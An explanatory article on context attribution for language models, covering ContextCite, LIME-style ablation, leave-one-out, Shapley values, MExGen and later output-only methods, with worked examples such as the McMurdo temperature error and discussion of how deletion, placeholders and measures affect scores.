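# Finding Which Context Passages a Language Model Relied On: ContextCite and LIME-Style Ablation

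## What context attribution asks and where LIME comes in

Context attribution means finding which parts of the text supplied to a language model led it to produce a particular statement. Chatbots and search assistants often answer from documents that software fetches and gives to the model with the user's question. A reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which of the fetched sentences influenced it, if any. Ablation methods delete some of the text, run the model again, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes.

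In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with eight billion parameters, a Wikipedia article on the climate of Antarctica and asked what the weather there is like in January. The model answered that January temperatures at McMurdo Station, on the coast, range from −26 °C to −3 °C, and also mentioned temperatures around 15 °C along the Antarctic Peninsula. Their method, ContextCite, then scored each of the article's 98 sentences. The highest scores, 58.1 and 33.9, went to the sentence with McMurdo's monthly means and the sentence with the Peninsula's temperatures. A sentence on how dry the continent is got 3.06, and the heading "Ice shelves" got −1.71.

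The answer mistakenly combines McMurdo's mean temperatures for August (−26 °C) and January (−3 °C), both given in the article, into a range for January. Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't mention this mistake, but it makes the example more instructive because the model misread one of the two sentences that mattered most.

The *context* is the text supplied with a question, here the article. A *source* is one unit of the context that receives a score. It can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. A *statement* is the part of the response to be explained, from a phrase to the whole answer. An *attribution score* is the number a method assigns to a source for its effect on the statement. The Antarctic scores are for the whole response, so they do not show which sentence the model relied on for the McMurdo claim. To find out, one would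 score the sources again with only that claim as the statement.

### The probability of a response

Measuring an effect on a statement requires a number that moves when the context changes, and language models supply one. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given everything that came before. The probability of a response is the product of these values for the tokens it contains:

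p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

C is the context, Q is the question, and r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the response R. For a statement in the middle of a response, the product runs over only the statement's tokens, and the earlier part of the response stays in the model's input unchanged.

Suppose the statement is "minus three degrees", with one token per word, and the model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36. If we delete the McMurdo sentence and run the model over the same three words, without generating new text, the probabilities might become 0.45, 0.1 and 0.8. The last one stays the same because "degrees" is easy to predict after "minus three", whatever the article contains. The product is now 0.036, a tenth of what it was.

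Products like this shrink quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Researchers therefore usually work with the *log-probability*, the natural logarithm of p, which turns the product into a sum. In the example, the log-probability drops by 2.30, from −1.02 to −3.32, as it does whenever the probability falls tenfold.

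ContextCite uses a different transformation, the *logit*, log(p/(1−p)). A logit can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1 and a log-probability cannot exceed 0. This suits a model that predicts by adding up weights, because the sum has no fixed bounds. In the example, the logit goes from −0.58 to −3.29. The logit and log-probability are nearly equal for improbable statements but diverge near certainty. For example, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the log-probability by 0.009 and the logit by 2.31.

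The earlier words of the response stay in place during every rerun, which can hide a later sentence's dependence on the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so deleting the birth date from the context may barely change the probability of the age, even though the age depends on it.

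### Causing a statement and supporting it

A high score means that the statement became less likely without the source. It doesn't show whether the source supports the statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen et al., 2023) named these two relations. *Contributive* attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, while *corroborative* attribution identifies the sources that support it, whether or not the model used them.

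Corroboration is a relation between two texts. Worledge and colleagues define it as a yes-or-no test with three common versions: the statement appears word for word in the source, paraphrases it, or follows logically from it. The test doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if another model had written it. Contribution relates a source to a particular model and requires a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened without that source. Their main definition covers only training data and uses a model trained without the document as the counterfactual. An appendix extends the idea to the context, using the model's output when the prompt lacks the source.

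The McMurdo sentence very probably contributed to the false January range, since it contains both figures and has one of the two top scores. But it does not corroborate the range, because it places −26 °C in August. A citation tool that searches for supporting text ought to find none for this claim, while a contributive method should point the reader to the misread line. MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) has a similar hypothetical case, in which an assistant finds an article that gives GPT-4's size as one trillion parameters and reports the figure for GPT-4o, a different model. Conversely, a sentence may fully support a statement and still score near zero, because the model had learned the fact in training and could produce it without the sentence.

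Worledge and colleagues distinguish a change in the probability of the original output from a change in its meaning. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the model answers "At least 3,000 kilometers" without the source, the source contributed to the content. If it answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not, although the original wording may have become far less probable. Scores based on log-probabilities or logits register both cases, so a sentence can score high merely because the model borrowed its phrasing. A user who cares about the fact has to remove the sentence and read what the model writes without it.

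### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate: *plausibility*, or how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

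An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness.

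This rules out the most natural check of a context attribution, which is to read the top-ranked sentence and see whether it looks right. The McMurdo sentence looks right because it shares two numbers with the answer, and a plain word search would have found it too. Evidence that the model used the sentence has to come from how the model behaves without it. Even then, faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, and researchers still dispute how well a deletion experiment reflects a model's internal computation.

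### LIME

The procedure of deleting parts of an input and fitting a simple model to the results comes largely from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. One test case was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Although it was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, LIME showed that one of its predictions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism".

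LIME first describes the input as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each part a person can recognize. For text, each entry stands for a word, 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The algorithm then makes altered copies of the input. For each copy it draws at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. The classifier scores every copy, and LIME looks for a simple model that reproduces those scores, above all for copies close to the original. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

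ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, and f(x) is the probability it assigns to the class being explained. G is the family of simple models, and g is any model in it. The function πₓ measures closeness to x. L is the error of g in approximating f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. ξ(x) is the argmin, the model g for which the sum of L and Ω(g) is smallest.

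Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the general scheme with linear models, so that g(z′) = w · z′. For an altered copy z, the list z′ records which words are still there, and g adds up the weights w of those words. The error and the closeness are

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the altered copies. D is a distance, which for text is the cosine distance (a measure of how far two texts differ in their mix of words), and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. With σ at 0.5, a copy at distance 0.1 gets weight 0.96, one at distance 0.5 gets 0.37, and one at distance 1 gets 0.02. The penalty Ω is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with LASSO, a form of linear regression whose penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. It then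 fits the weights of the chosen words by least squares. These weights are the explanation, with positive weights marking words that pushed toward the class and negative weights marking words that pushed away from it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged limits to this method. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to x, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully, so they propose measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. The choice of parts also limits what the method can explain. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", deleting patches of a photograph will not reveal why. Likewise, a method that only keeps or deletes sentences cannot trace an answer to the order of the sentences. The random draws also add uncertainty to the explanation, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

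LIME becomes a method of context attribution when sentences of the context replace words and the probability of a statement replaces the probability of a class. The substitution is natural because, as Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) observe in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, a class prediction amounts to a response one token long. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest from 5,000 altered copies of the input in under three seconds on a laptop. With a language model, every copy requires another pass through a large network with a long document as input, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that LIME's default of thousands of samples can be prohibitive. ContextCite is roughly LIME for generated text with equal weight on every ablation, and a few dozen ablations are often enough for it.

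### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest alternative to fitting a model is *leave-one-out*, which removes each source alone and records the change. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the score as the log-probability of the response with the full context minus its log-probability without the source. For the invented McMurdo deletion, the score is 2.30. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that an exact calculation takes one model run per part of the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted an average of 166 sentences per article in TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and 872 in the longest.

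The *Shapley value* is a source's average marginal effect over all possible orders of adding the sources. Suppose source A alone raises the log-probability by 3, source B alone by 1, and both together by 5. A adds 3 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3.5. B's, calculated the same way, is 1.5. The two values sum to the joint effect of 5, whereas the leave-one-out scores, 4 and 2, sum to 6.

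An exact Shapley calculation needs a result for every subset of the sources, and the 98 Antarctic sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, so researchers estimate it instead. Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that LIME's coefficients estimate Shapley values if the closeness weights are chosen in a particular way. In experiments on reordering and pruning retrieved text, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found the Shapley value preferable when accuracy mattered most and leave-one-out reasonable when computing power was limited.

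### The steps in order

Whichever method a practitioner picks, the work runs in roughly this sequence:

1. Choose the statement to explain, either the whole response or a single claim in it.
2. Divide the context into sources, and leave the question and the instructions untouched.
3. Decide what happens to a removed source. It can vanish, or a placeholder can take its position.
4. Decide what to measure. Log-probabilities and logits require access to the model's token probabilities. Where a company's interface returns only text, the measure has to be some similarity between the old response and the new one.
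5. Choose the ablations, one source at a time or random subsets, and run the model on each.
6. Turn the measurements into scores, by subtraction for leave-one-out or by fitting a sparse linear model in the manner of LIME.
7. Keep some ablations out of the fit and check whether the scores predict their effects.
8. Read the highest-scoring sources against the statement, because the scores leave open whether those sources support it.

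## Choosing what to remove, how to remove it and what to measure

Every method for scoring sources requires choosing how to divide the context into units, how to measure a change in the answer, and what, if anything, to put in place of a removed unit. These choices can change which sentences rank highest. Much of the evidence on the first two choices comes from MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models), a framework whose final version Monteiro Paes and colleagues published in 2025. MExGen adapts LIME, leave-one-out and an approximation of the Shapley value to models that generate text from long documents.

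### Documents, sentences, phrases or words

Removing text in large units requires fewer model runs. Five retrieved documents need only five scores, but if a ten-page document scores high, the reader still has to search ten pages. Single words locate an effect more precisely, but a long context has thousands of them, and deleting a word usually breaks the sentence around it. Sentences are the common compromise because a sentence typically makes a claim that a reader can check and stays grammatical when the sentences around it are removed.

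Even a single sentence can be too small a unit to remove. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) turned the fact boxes of Wikipedia biographies into lists of short sentences and had language models write biographies from them. In the list for the baseball player Craig Paquette, one sentence gives his statistics as ".239 99 377", and another, three sentences later, explains that these are his batting average, home runs and runs batted in. Llama-3.1-8B wrote that he hit 379 home runs and batted in 999 runs. Neither sentence is much use to the model without the other, so anyone investigating this error should remove and score the two together.

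MExGen works from coarse to fine. It scores paragraphs or sentences first, splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then scores the whole mixture again. A grammar parser finds the phrases, which can have up to ten words, and a second pass rejoins fragments so that "to the store" stays in one piece. To decide which units to split, MExGen rescales the scores:

ψₛ = 2 · (ξₛ − min ξ) / (max ξ − min ξ) − 1

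Here ξₛ is the attribution score of unit s, and ψₛ is that score rescaled to run from −1 for the lowest-scoring unit to 1 for the highest. MExGen splits a unit if its score is among the k highest and its ψₛ is at least φ. In the tests with a small summarization model, k was 3 and φ was about one third. With those settings, if four sentences score 10, 7, 2 and 0, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.4, −0.6 and −1. MExGen splits only the first two, because the third is below φ.

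This can greatly reduce the number of model runs. Suppose an article has 30 sentences of five phrases each, and the method needs ten runs per unit. Scoring all 150 phrases directly takes 1,500 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 300, and splitting the top three leaves 27 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 420, for a total of 720. The drawback is that the method never splits a low-scoring sentence. If one phrase in a sentence made the statement more likely and another made it less likely, the two effects can cancel, and the method will miss both phrases.

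The length of a unit also affects its rank. Removing a long sentence usually takes out more information than removing a short phrase, so the sentence tends to score higher. In their tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues divided each score by the number of tokens in the unit, which puts a short phrase ahead of a long sentence with the same score. This makes sense for shortening a prompt, but a person checking an answer probably cares more about the undivided score.

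Some text should be left out of the scoring, because an instruction can otherwise receive much of the credit for an answer. MExGen lets the user exempt punctuation, formatting and the operator's standing instructions, and in question answering it exempts the question too. Rezaee and colleagues also tested their method on questions from a Reddit forum, where many posts end with a request to explain as if to a five-year-old. For part of an answer about why people say "half a dozen", their method gave that request a weight of 0.82 and the question itself 0.18. GPT-4o Mini, which rated the same sentences for comparison, gave the request zero. The request may well have shaped the wording of the answer, but scoring it doesn't help trace a fact to a document.

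### Measuring with probabilities

When the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen measures the average log-probability of the original answer, a measure it calls Log Prob:

S(x; y, f) = (1/ℓ) · [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)]

Here f is the language model, x is the input after an ablation, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens of the original answer y. The model takes the original answer as input and generates no new text.

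Dividing a drop by the statement's length in tokens makes drops comparable between short and long statements. In the earlier "minus three degrees" example, the drop of 2.30 over three tokens becomes 0.77 per token. The division doesn't change the order of the sources for a single statement.

Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step. Removing crucial evidence can push the original token off that list, in which case the measurement fails where the effect is largest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoided this problem for Granite 3.3, an open model from IBM, by submitting the answer as part of the input and requesting the log-probabilities of the input tokens.

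### Measuring when only text comes back

Many interfaces return only text. The model then has to write a new answer after each ablation, and a *scalarizer*, a function that turns text into a number, scores how similar the new answer is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an example in which the model is asked where Beyoncé was born. The first sentence of the context introduces her as a singer, songwriter and actress, and the second reads "Born and raised in Houston she rose to fame in the late 1990s". The original answer is that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the context doesn't contain the answer, and the score is 0.01. If the second sentence is cut to "Born and raised in Houston", the answer stays the same and the score is 1. If it is cut further, to "Born in Houston", the model answers that she was born in Houston,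 and the score is 0.4, even though this still fully answers the question.

MExGen includes five text-only scalarizers. The last two columns of the table give the rank correlation between each one's scores and those from Log Prob, where 1 means the units are in the same order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. DistilBART, a summarization model with 306 million parameters, generated the summaries, and Flan-T5-Large, which has 770 million, generated the answers.

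| Scalarizer | How it compares the new answer with the original | Agreement with Log Prob: summaries | Agreement with Log Prob: answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and measures the angle between the two lists | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | Pairs up the tokens of the two texts by the similarity of their embeddings in context, and combines the matches | 0.58 | 0.47 |
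| BARTScore | Measures how probable a second language model finds the original answer when it reads the new one | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| SUMM | Works much like BARTScore; modeled on an example in the SHAP software library | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Entailment | Uses a classifier's odds that each answer follows logically from the other | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The text-only scalarizers agree with one another much better, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95. They differ from Log Prob because the models in these tests always wrote the most likely next token, so the answer can stay the same when its probability changes. Suppose an ablation lowers the probability of "Houston" from 0.95 to 0.55. "Houston" is still the most likely word, so the text-only scores don't change, while Log Prob drops clearly. If the probability falls a little further and another word becomes more likely, the text changes abruptly.

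Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested how well scores computed with one scalarizer perform when evaluated with another. For each scalarizer, they removed the highest-scoring text and measured the change in the answer in several ways. Log Prob did well on all of these measures, so they recommend it whenever probabilities are available. BERTScore came closest to it in the summarization test. The text-only scalarizers add little computation themselves, since the models that compute them have at most 1.5 billion parameters, but they require the language model to generate a full answer for each ablation instead of only computing the probability of an existing one.

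### C-LIME and its tests

MExGen's version of LIME, called C-LIME, fits a weight to each unit by solving

ξ = argmin over w of [ Σ π(zᵢ) · (w · zᵢ − S(xᵢ; y, f))² + λR(w) ]

The sum runs over the ablated inputs x₁ to xₙ. The ablation vector zᵢ has a 1 for each unit that xᵢ keeps and a 0 for each unit it omits. S is Log Prob or one of the scalarizers, π(zᵢ) is the weight of that ablation in the fit, R(w) is an optional penalty on the weights, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The fitted weights ξ are the attribution scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments so that every unit would receive a rank.

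C-LIME makes about five or ten ablations per unit, whereas LIME makes thousands regardless of the text's length. C-LIME also removes at most two or three units at a time. Its weights π depend on the number of units removed rather than on a distance. Each number of removed units gets the same total weight, split equally among the possible ablations of that size. For example, with ten sentences and at most two removals, there is one way to remove none, ten ways to remove one and 45 ways to remove two, so the intact context has a weight of 1, each single removal 1/10 and each pair 1/45.

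For the automated tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked units first, until a fifth of the tokens were gone, and plotted how much the answer changed from the original. The area under this curve is large if the ranking puts the influential text first. They tested eight combinations of four models and three datasets, two of news articles to summarize and one of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They mainly compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's standard method for text, which estimates Shapley values for stretches of tokens. They gave PartitionSHAP at least as many model runs as MExGen.

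C-LIME had a larger area than PartitionSHAP, and so did better, in seven of the eight comparisons. For DistilBART's summaries, C-LIME's area was 13.6 and PartitionSHAP's was 9.4. For Llama-3-8B's answers to questions, the areas were 56.4 and 38.5. PartitionSHAP was slightly ahead, 33.2 to 32.1, when Flan-UL2 summarized articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. C-LIME could be compared directly with ordinary LIME in only one of the eight settings, where it did clearly better with the same units and the same number of runs.

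Leave-one-out, the simplest method in MExGen, was never more than 2.5 points behind C-LIME, so most of C-LIME's advantage over PartitionSHAP can't come from fitting a linear model. Some of it probably comes from the choice of units, since MExGen splits the text at sentence and phrase boundaries. For the larger models, leave-one-out also chose the sentences that C-LIME then examined in detail.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested whether models can report which parts of an article they used. They numbered the units and had DeepSeek-V3 and Granite 3.3 list the ones most important to their summaries. With Log Prob as the measure, C-LIME's area was about twice that of Granite's own list on one dataset (18.9 against 9.5) and more than twice on the other. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, and on the CNN and Daily Mail articles the areas were nearly equal (14.1 against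 13.5). Because the larger model did better and all the models in the main tests date from before 2025, these results may understate how well current models can rank their own sources.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also ran a user study. They recruited 96 machine learning practitioners at a large technology company and kept the responses of 88. The participants read news articles with summaries by DistilBART and made seven comparisons between pairs of highlighted texts, where darker colors marked higher scores. When asked which highlighting better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose BERTScore and 35% chose Log Prob. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose Log Prob. They also rated C-LIME above the Shapley approximation in MExGen, a statistically significant difference. A slight majority, 56%, preferred a mixture of sentences and phrases to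 sentences alone, but a difference of that size could be chance.

These ratings don't match the measurements well. For the same model and dataset, C-LIME and the Shapley approximation had nearly equal scores, 13.6 and 13.8, yet people saw a difference between them. PartitionSHAP scored much lower, at 9.4, but people did not reliably rate it below C-LIME. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perceptions. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is evidence of plausibility, so the preference for BERTScore doesn't justify choosing it over Log Prob when a user wants to know what influenced the model.

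### Output-only methods since 2025

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, score the influence of each word in a prompt using only the model's output. Their method, gSMILE, deletes or replaces words and collects a new answer for each altered prompt. It measures how much the answer changed using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of word embeddings into another. It then fits a linear model that predicts these distances from the words that remain, giving more weight to prompts closer to the original. Because the distance compares whole answers, gSMILE can't isolate the effect on a single statement, as a method that measures the statement's probability can.

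gSMILE runs a significance test on each altered answer and discards those that did not change significantly. This step looks questionable, because an answer that stays the same after a word is removed is evidence that the word didn't matter. A fit without such cases may exaggerate the influence of the words.

Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE with only ten prompts, each altered 64 times, on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 2.1. The prompts were short, such as a question about the meaning of life, and came without documents. The researchers marked the words they considered essential and checked whether gSMILE ranked those words above the rest. It scored between 0.84 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To assess faithfulness, they compared these scores with the models' published accuracy on benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.994. But the correlation rests on three data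 points, one per model, and a model's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the highlighted words caused its answers. gSMILE can score individual words through a text-only interface, but it remains largely untested on retrieved documents.

Rezaee and colleagues moved most of the computation to a training phase. They collected 20,000 prompts and responses from the language model they wanted to explain and trained a smaller network to predict whether a prompt and a response belong together. The network outputs an *energy*, which is low for pairs that fit and high for mismatches. To make it attend to individual sentences, they trained it on partial prompts and partial responses, contrasting true pairs with pairs whose prompt and response came from different conversations.

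A second network, the interpreter, then learns to choose the prompt sentences behind a given sentence of the response. It gives each prompt sentence a value between 0 and 1 and minimizes

E(chosen sentences, statement) − E(remaining sentences, statement) + λ · (sum of the values)

E is the energy. The first term rewards a selection that fits the statement, the second rewards leaving out only sentences that don't fit it, and the third keeps the selection small. Once trained, the interpreter needs no further calls to the language model. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that it makes up for the calls used in training after 20 prompts, compared with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt. Compared with a method that needs 50 calls per prompt, it would take 400 prompts. The interpreter estimates the answer from patterns in other prompts, without measuring how ablating the current prompt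 affects the model. Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modeling.

Two versions of LIME that work on whole sentences serve as comparisons. Both delete up to 1,000 random sets of sentences per prompt and fit the results with LASSO, giving more weight to ablations that leave most of the prompt in place. The grey-box version has access to probabilities, so it measures the log-probability of the original sentence. The black-box version has access only to text, so it has the model write a new response each time and computes the BERTScore between that response and the original sentence.

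To test the selected sentences, Rezaee and colleagues had the model write one biography from those sentences alone and another from everything else. A classifier measured how strongly each biography implied the original statement, and the method's score is the difference between the two results. On Llama-3.1-8B, grey-box LIME scored 0.149, black-box LIME 0.131, leave-one-out with probabilities 0.123, the trained interpreter 0.108, the model's own ranking of its sources 0.066, and random selection −0.244.

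So LIME did only 0.018 worse without access to probabilities, little more than the variation between repeated runs. That is encouraging for users of closed models, but the test scores newly written text, as black-box LIME does. The classifier also had only two labels, "implied" and "contradicted", so a text that doesn't mention the fact can still get a middling score. This makes the differences between methods harder to interpret.

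The result for self-explanation differed on the second model, Gemma-2-9B, where the model's own ranking scored 0.289, ahead of black-box LIME at 0.250 and the interpreter at 0.228. Together with the near tie for DeepSeek-V3, this suggests that the advantage of ablation over asking the model depends a good deal on the model and the task.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Rezaee and colleagues included a simple baseline that selects every prompt sentence sharing names, numbers or similar words with the statement. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline scored 0.060 in the entailment test and black-box LIME scored 0.131. When they measured the log-probability of the original wording instead, the baseline scored 0.725 and black-box LIME 0.421. A method scores well on log-probability if it finds the text that the model copied, and on entailment if it finds any text from which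 the model can restate the fact. Users have to decide which of these they mean by "relied on" before choosing a measure.

### What deletion does to the remaining text

Most methods remove a source by deleting it, including MExGen, ContextCite and both versions of LIME in Rezaee and colleagues' study. However, deletion can leave text that no one would have written. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which can become "movie bad" when LIME deletes words. Such fragments are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that they differ from the data on which the model was trained. The model may respond to them unpredictably, and the surrogate model then fits those responses too.

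Deleting whole sentences avoids most of the broken grammar, but it can still cut the links between sentences. In MExGen's example about Beyoncé, removing the first sentence leaves a context that begins "Born and raised in Houston she rose to fame", and nothing in it identifies "she". The model has to infer that "she" is the person in the question.

Suppose a model that knows nothing about Beyoncé gives the answer "Houston" a probability of 0.95 with both sentences, 0.60 with only the second and 0.10 with only the first. The leave-one-out scores are

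first sentence: log 0.95 − log 0.60 = 0.46

second sentence: log 0.95 − log 0.10 = 2.25

The first sentence has a positive score even though it doesn't mention a birthplace. In one sense the score is correct, because the model needed the name to interpret the pronoun. But a reader who expects a high-scoring sentence to contain evidence about Houston will find none. If we replace "she" with her name before running any ablations, the first sentence's score should fall to nearly zero, although the facts haven't changed.

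The damage is worse when the context mentions someone else. If a sentence about another woman came before these two, deleting the introduction of Beyoncé would make the pronoun refer to the other woman, and the context would read as if she were born in Houston. The model might then answer that Beyoncé's birthplace isn't given. The drop in probability would reflect a misreading caused by the deletion. Words such as "however", "the latter" and "for this reason" carry the same risk, as do headings whose paragraphs have been deleted.

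Deleting a sentence also shifts the text after it. When half of a 98-sentence article is removed, the last sentence moves to near position 49 and has different text around it. If the model gives more attention to some positions than to others, part of the measured effect comes from this shift. Random ablations spread this effect over many arrangements, whereas leave-one-out always shifts every other sentence when it removes the first and none when it removes the last.

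For all these reasons, a change after a removal need not mean that the model lost evidence. Models also react to additions and deletions that have no bearing on the question. Dehghani and colleagues added one irrelevant token to the end of each of their ten prompts and compared the words that gSMILE marked as important before and after. The share of all marked words that both versions had in common was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. Some of the difference between versions may be noise from gSMILE's random alterations, since its scores for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1 also varied more than those for GPT-3.5 when the researchers repeated the analysis of a single prompt. A practitioner can guard against both irrelevant reactions and noise by also removing a few sentences that are clearly unrelated to the answer. Their scores show how large a score can be without any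 loss of evidence, so a score no larger than theirs is weak evidence that the model relied on a source.

### Placeholders, rewrites and partial masks

A removed unit can be replaced with a placeholder instead of simply being deleted. In the first version of their work, Monteiro Paes and colleagues mentioned a mask token as one possible placeholder. Models such as BERT are trained with a special mask token, but for most models that write answers, a mask is just an unusual string. A phrase like "sentence removed" is easier to interpret, but it also signals that information is missing, which may itself make a refusal more likely. A placeholder preserves the positions of later text only if it is as long as the text it replaces.

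Another option is to replace the removed words with fluent text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used a BERT model to fill the gaps with different words that suited the sentence, and found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty. LIME-LLM uses a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each ablation vector, Claude writes one new text, which must keep every word marked 1 and replace the words marked 0 with something that reads naturally. Half of the 20 texts are supposed to preserve the classifier's original prediction, and the other half to push it toward a different one. LIME-LLM then fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions, giving more weight to texts that resemble the original in wording and meaning.

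Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability, with 50 texts for each. They compared its word scores with the words that human annotators had marked as decisive. On a scale where random scores get 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 for sentiment and 0.598 for grammar. Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the classifier's internals, scored 0.665 and 0.540. LIME-LLM improved on standard LIME by 34% for sentiment, 87% for hate speech and 135% for grammar.

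The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because it implies that LIME scored about 0.25 on grammar. That is far worse than chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would have given about 0.75. This suggests a problem with the direction of the scores as well as noise from broken text. The benchmark scores explanations by their agreement with people, so it measures plausibility. All three tasks involve short texts and classifiers, so they don't show whether fluent replacement improves the attribution of generated answers to documents.

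The main objection to rewriting is that the rewriter adds content of its own. Mihaila and colleagues make this objection to LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model freely paraphrases the input. A paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone at once, so a linear model can't separate their effects on the prediction. LLiMe scored only 0.439 for sentiment. LIME-LLM reduces the problem by keeping the other words fixed, but doesn't remove it. Claude chooses the new words to produce a specified prediction, and the method deliberately replaces words that already seem important. The fitted scores may therefore partly reflect which words Claude predicts will matter to the classifier.

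With documents, the added content can conflict with the original evidence. If a rewriter replaced the McMurdo sentence with a fluent one that gave different temperatures, the probability of "minus three degrees" would fall, but we couldn't tell whether it fell because the old figure was missing or because the new one contradicted it. A replacement on an unrelated subject avoids the contradiction but brings back the problem of irrelevant text. Deletion adds no claims, except any created when the remaining sentences run together.

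The last option is to weaken a source without removing it. Rezaee and colleagues do this inside their own surrogate while training the interpreter, using the values between 0 and 1 to scale the embeddings of the prompt sentences. The language model itself never receives a partly removed sentence. The sketching method of Liaw and colleagues reduces the language model's own attention, the mechanism through which it uses earlier tokens when processing later ones. The text stays in place, so positions don't shift. But this requires access to the model's internals, and the model also wasn't trained on sentences at half strength.

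## Running ContextCite step by step

ContextCite starts from a response that the model has already written. The user supplies the model, the context, the question and the response, and sets two numbers: the number of ablations, n, and the strength of the LASSO penalty, λ. The output is one score per source. The algorithm of Cohen-Wang and colleagues has six steps:

1. Split the context into d sources.
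2. Draw n ablation vectors. Each vector v has d entries, v₁ to v_d, and a fair coin decides whether an entry is 1 (keep the source) or 0 (remove it). All 2ᵈ possible vectors are therefore equally likely.
3. For each vector, join the kept sources into a shorter context and have the model compute f(v), the probability of the original response given that context and the question. The response itself never changes.
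4. Turn each probability f(v) into a logit, g(v).
5. Fit the surrogate model ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d to the n vectors and their logits, using LASSO.
6. Return the weights w₁ to w_d as the attribution scores. The constant b, which is the predicted logit with every source removed, belongs to no source.

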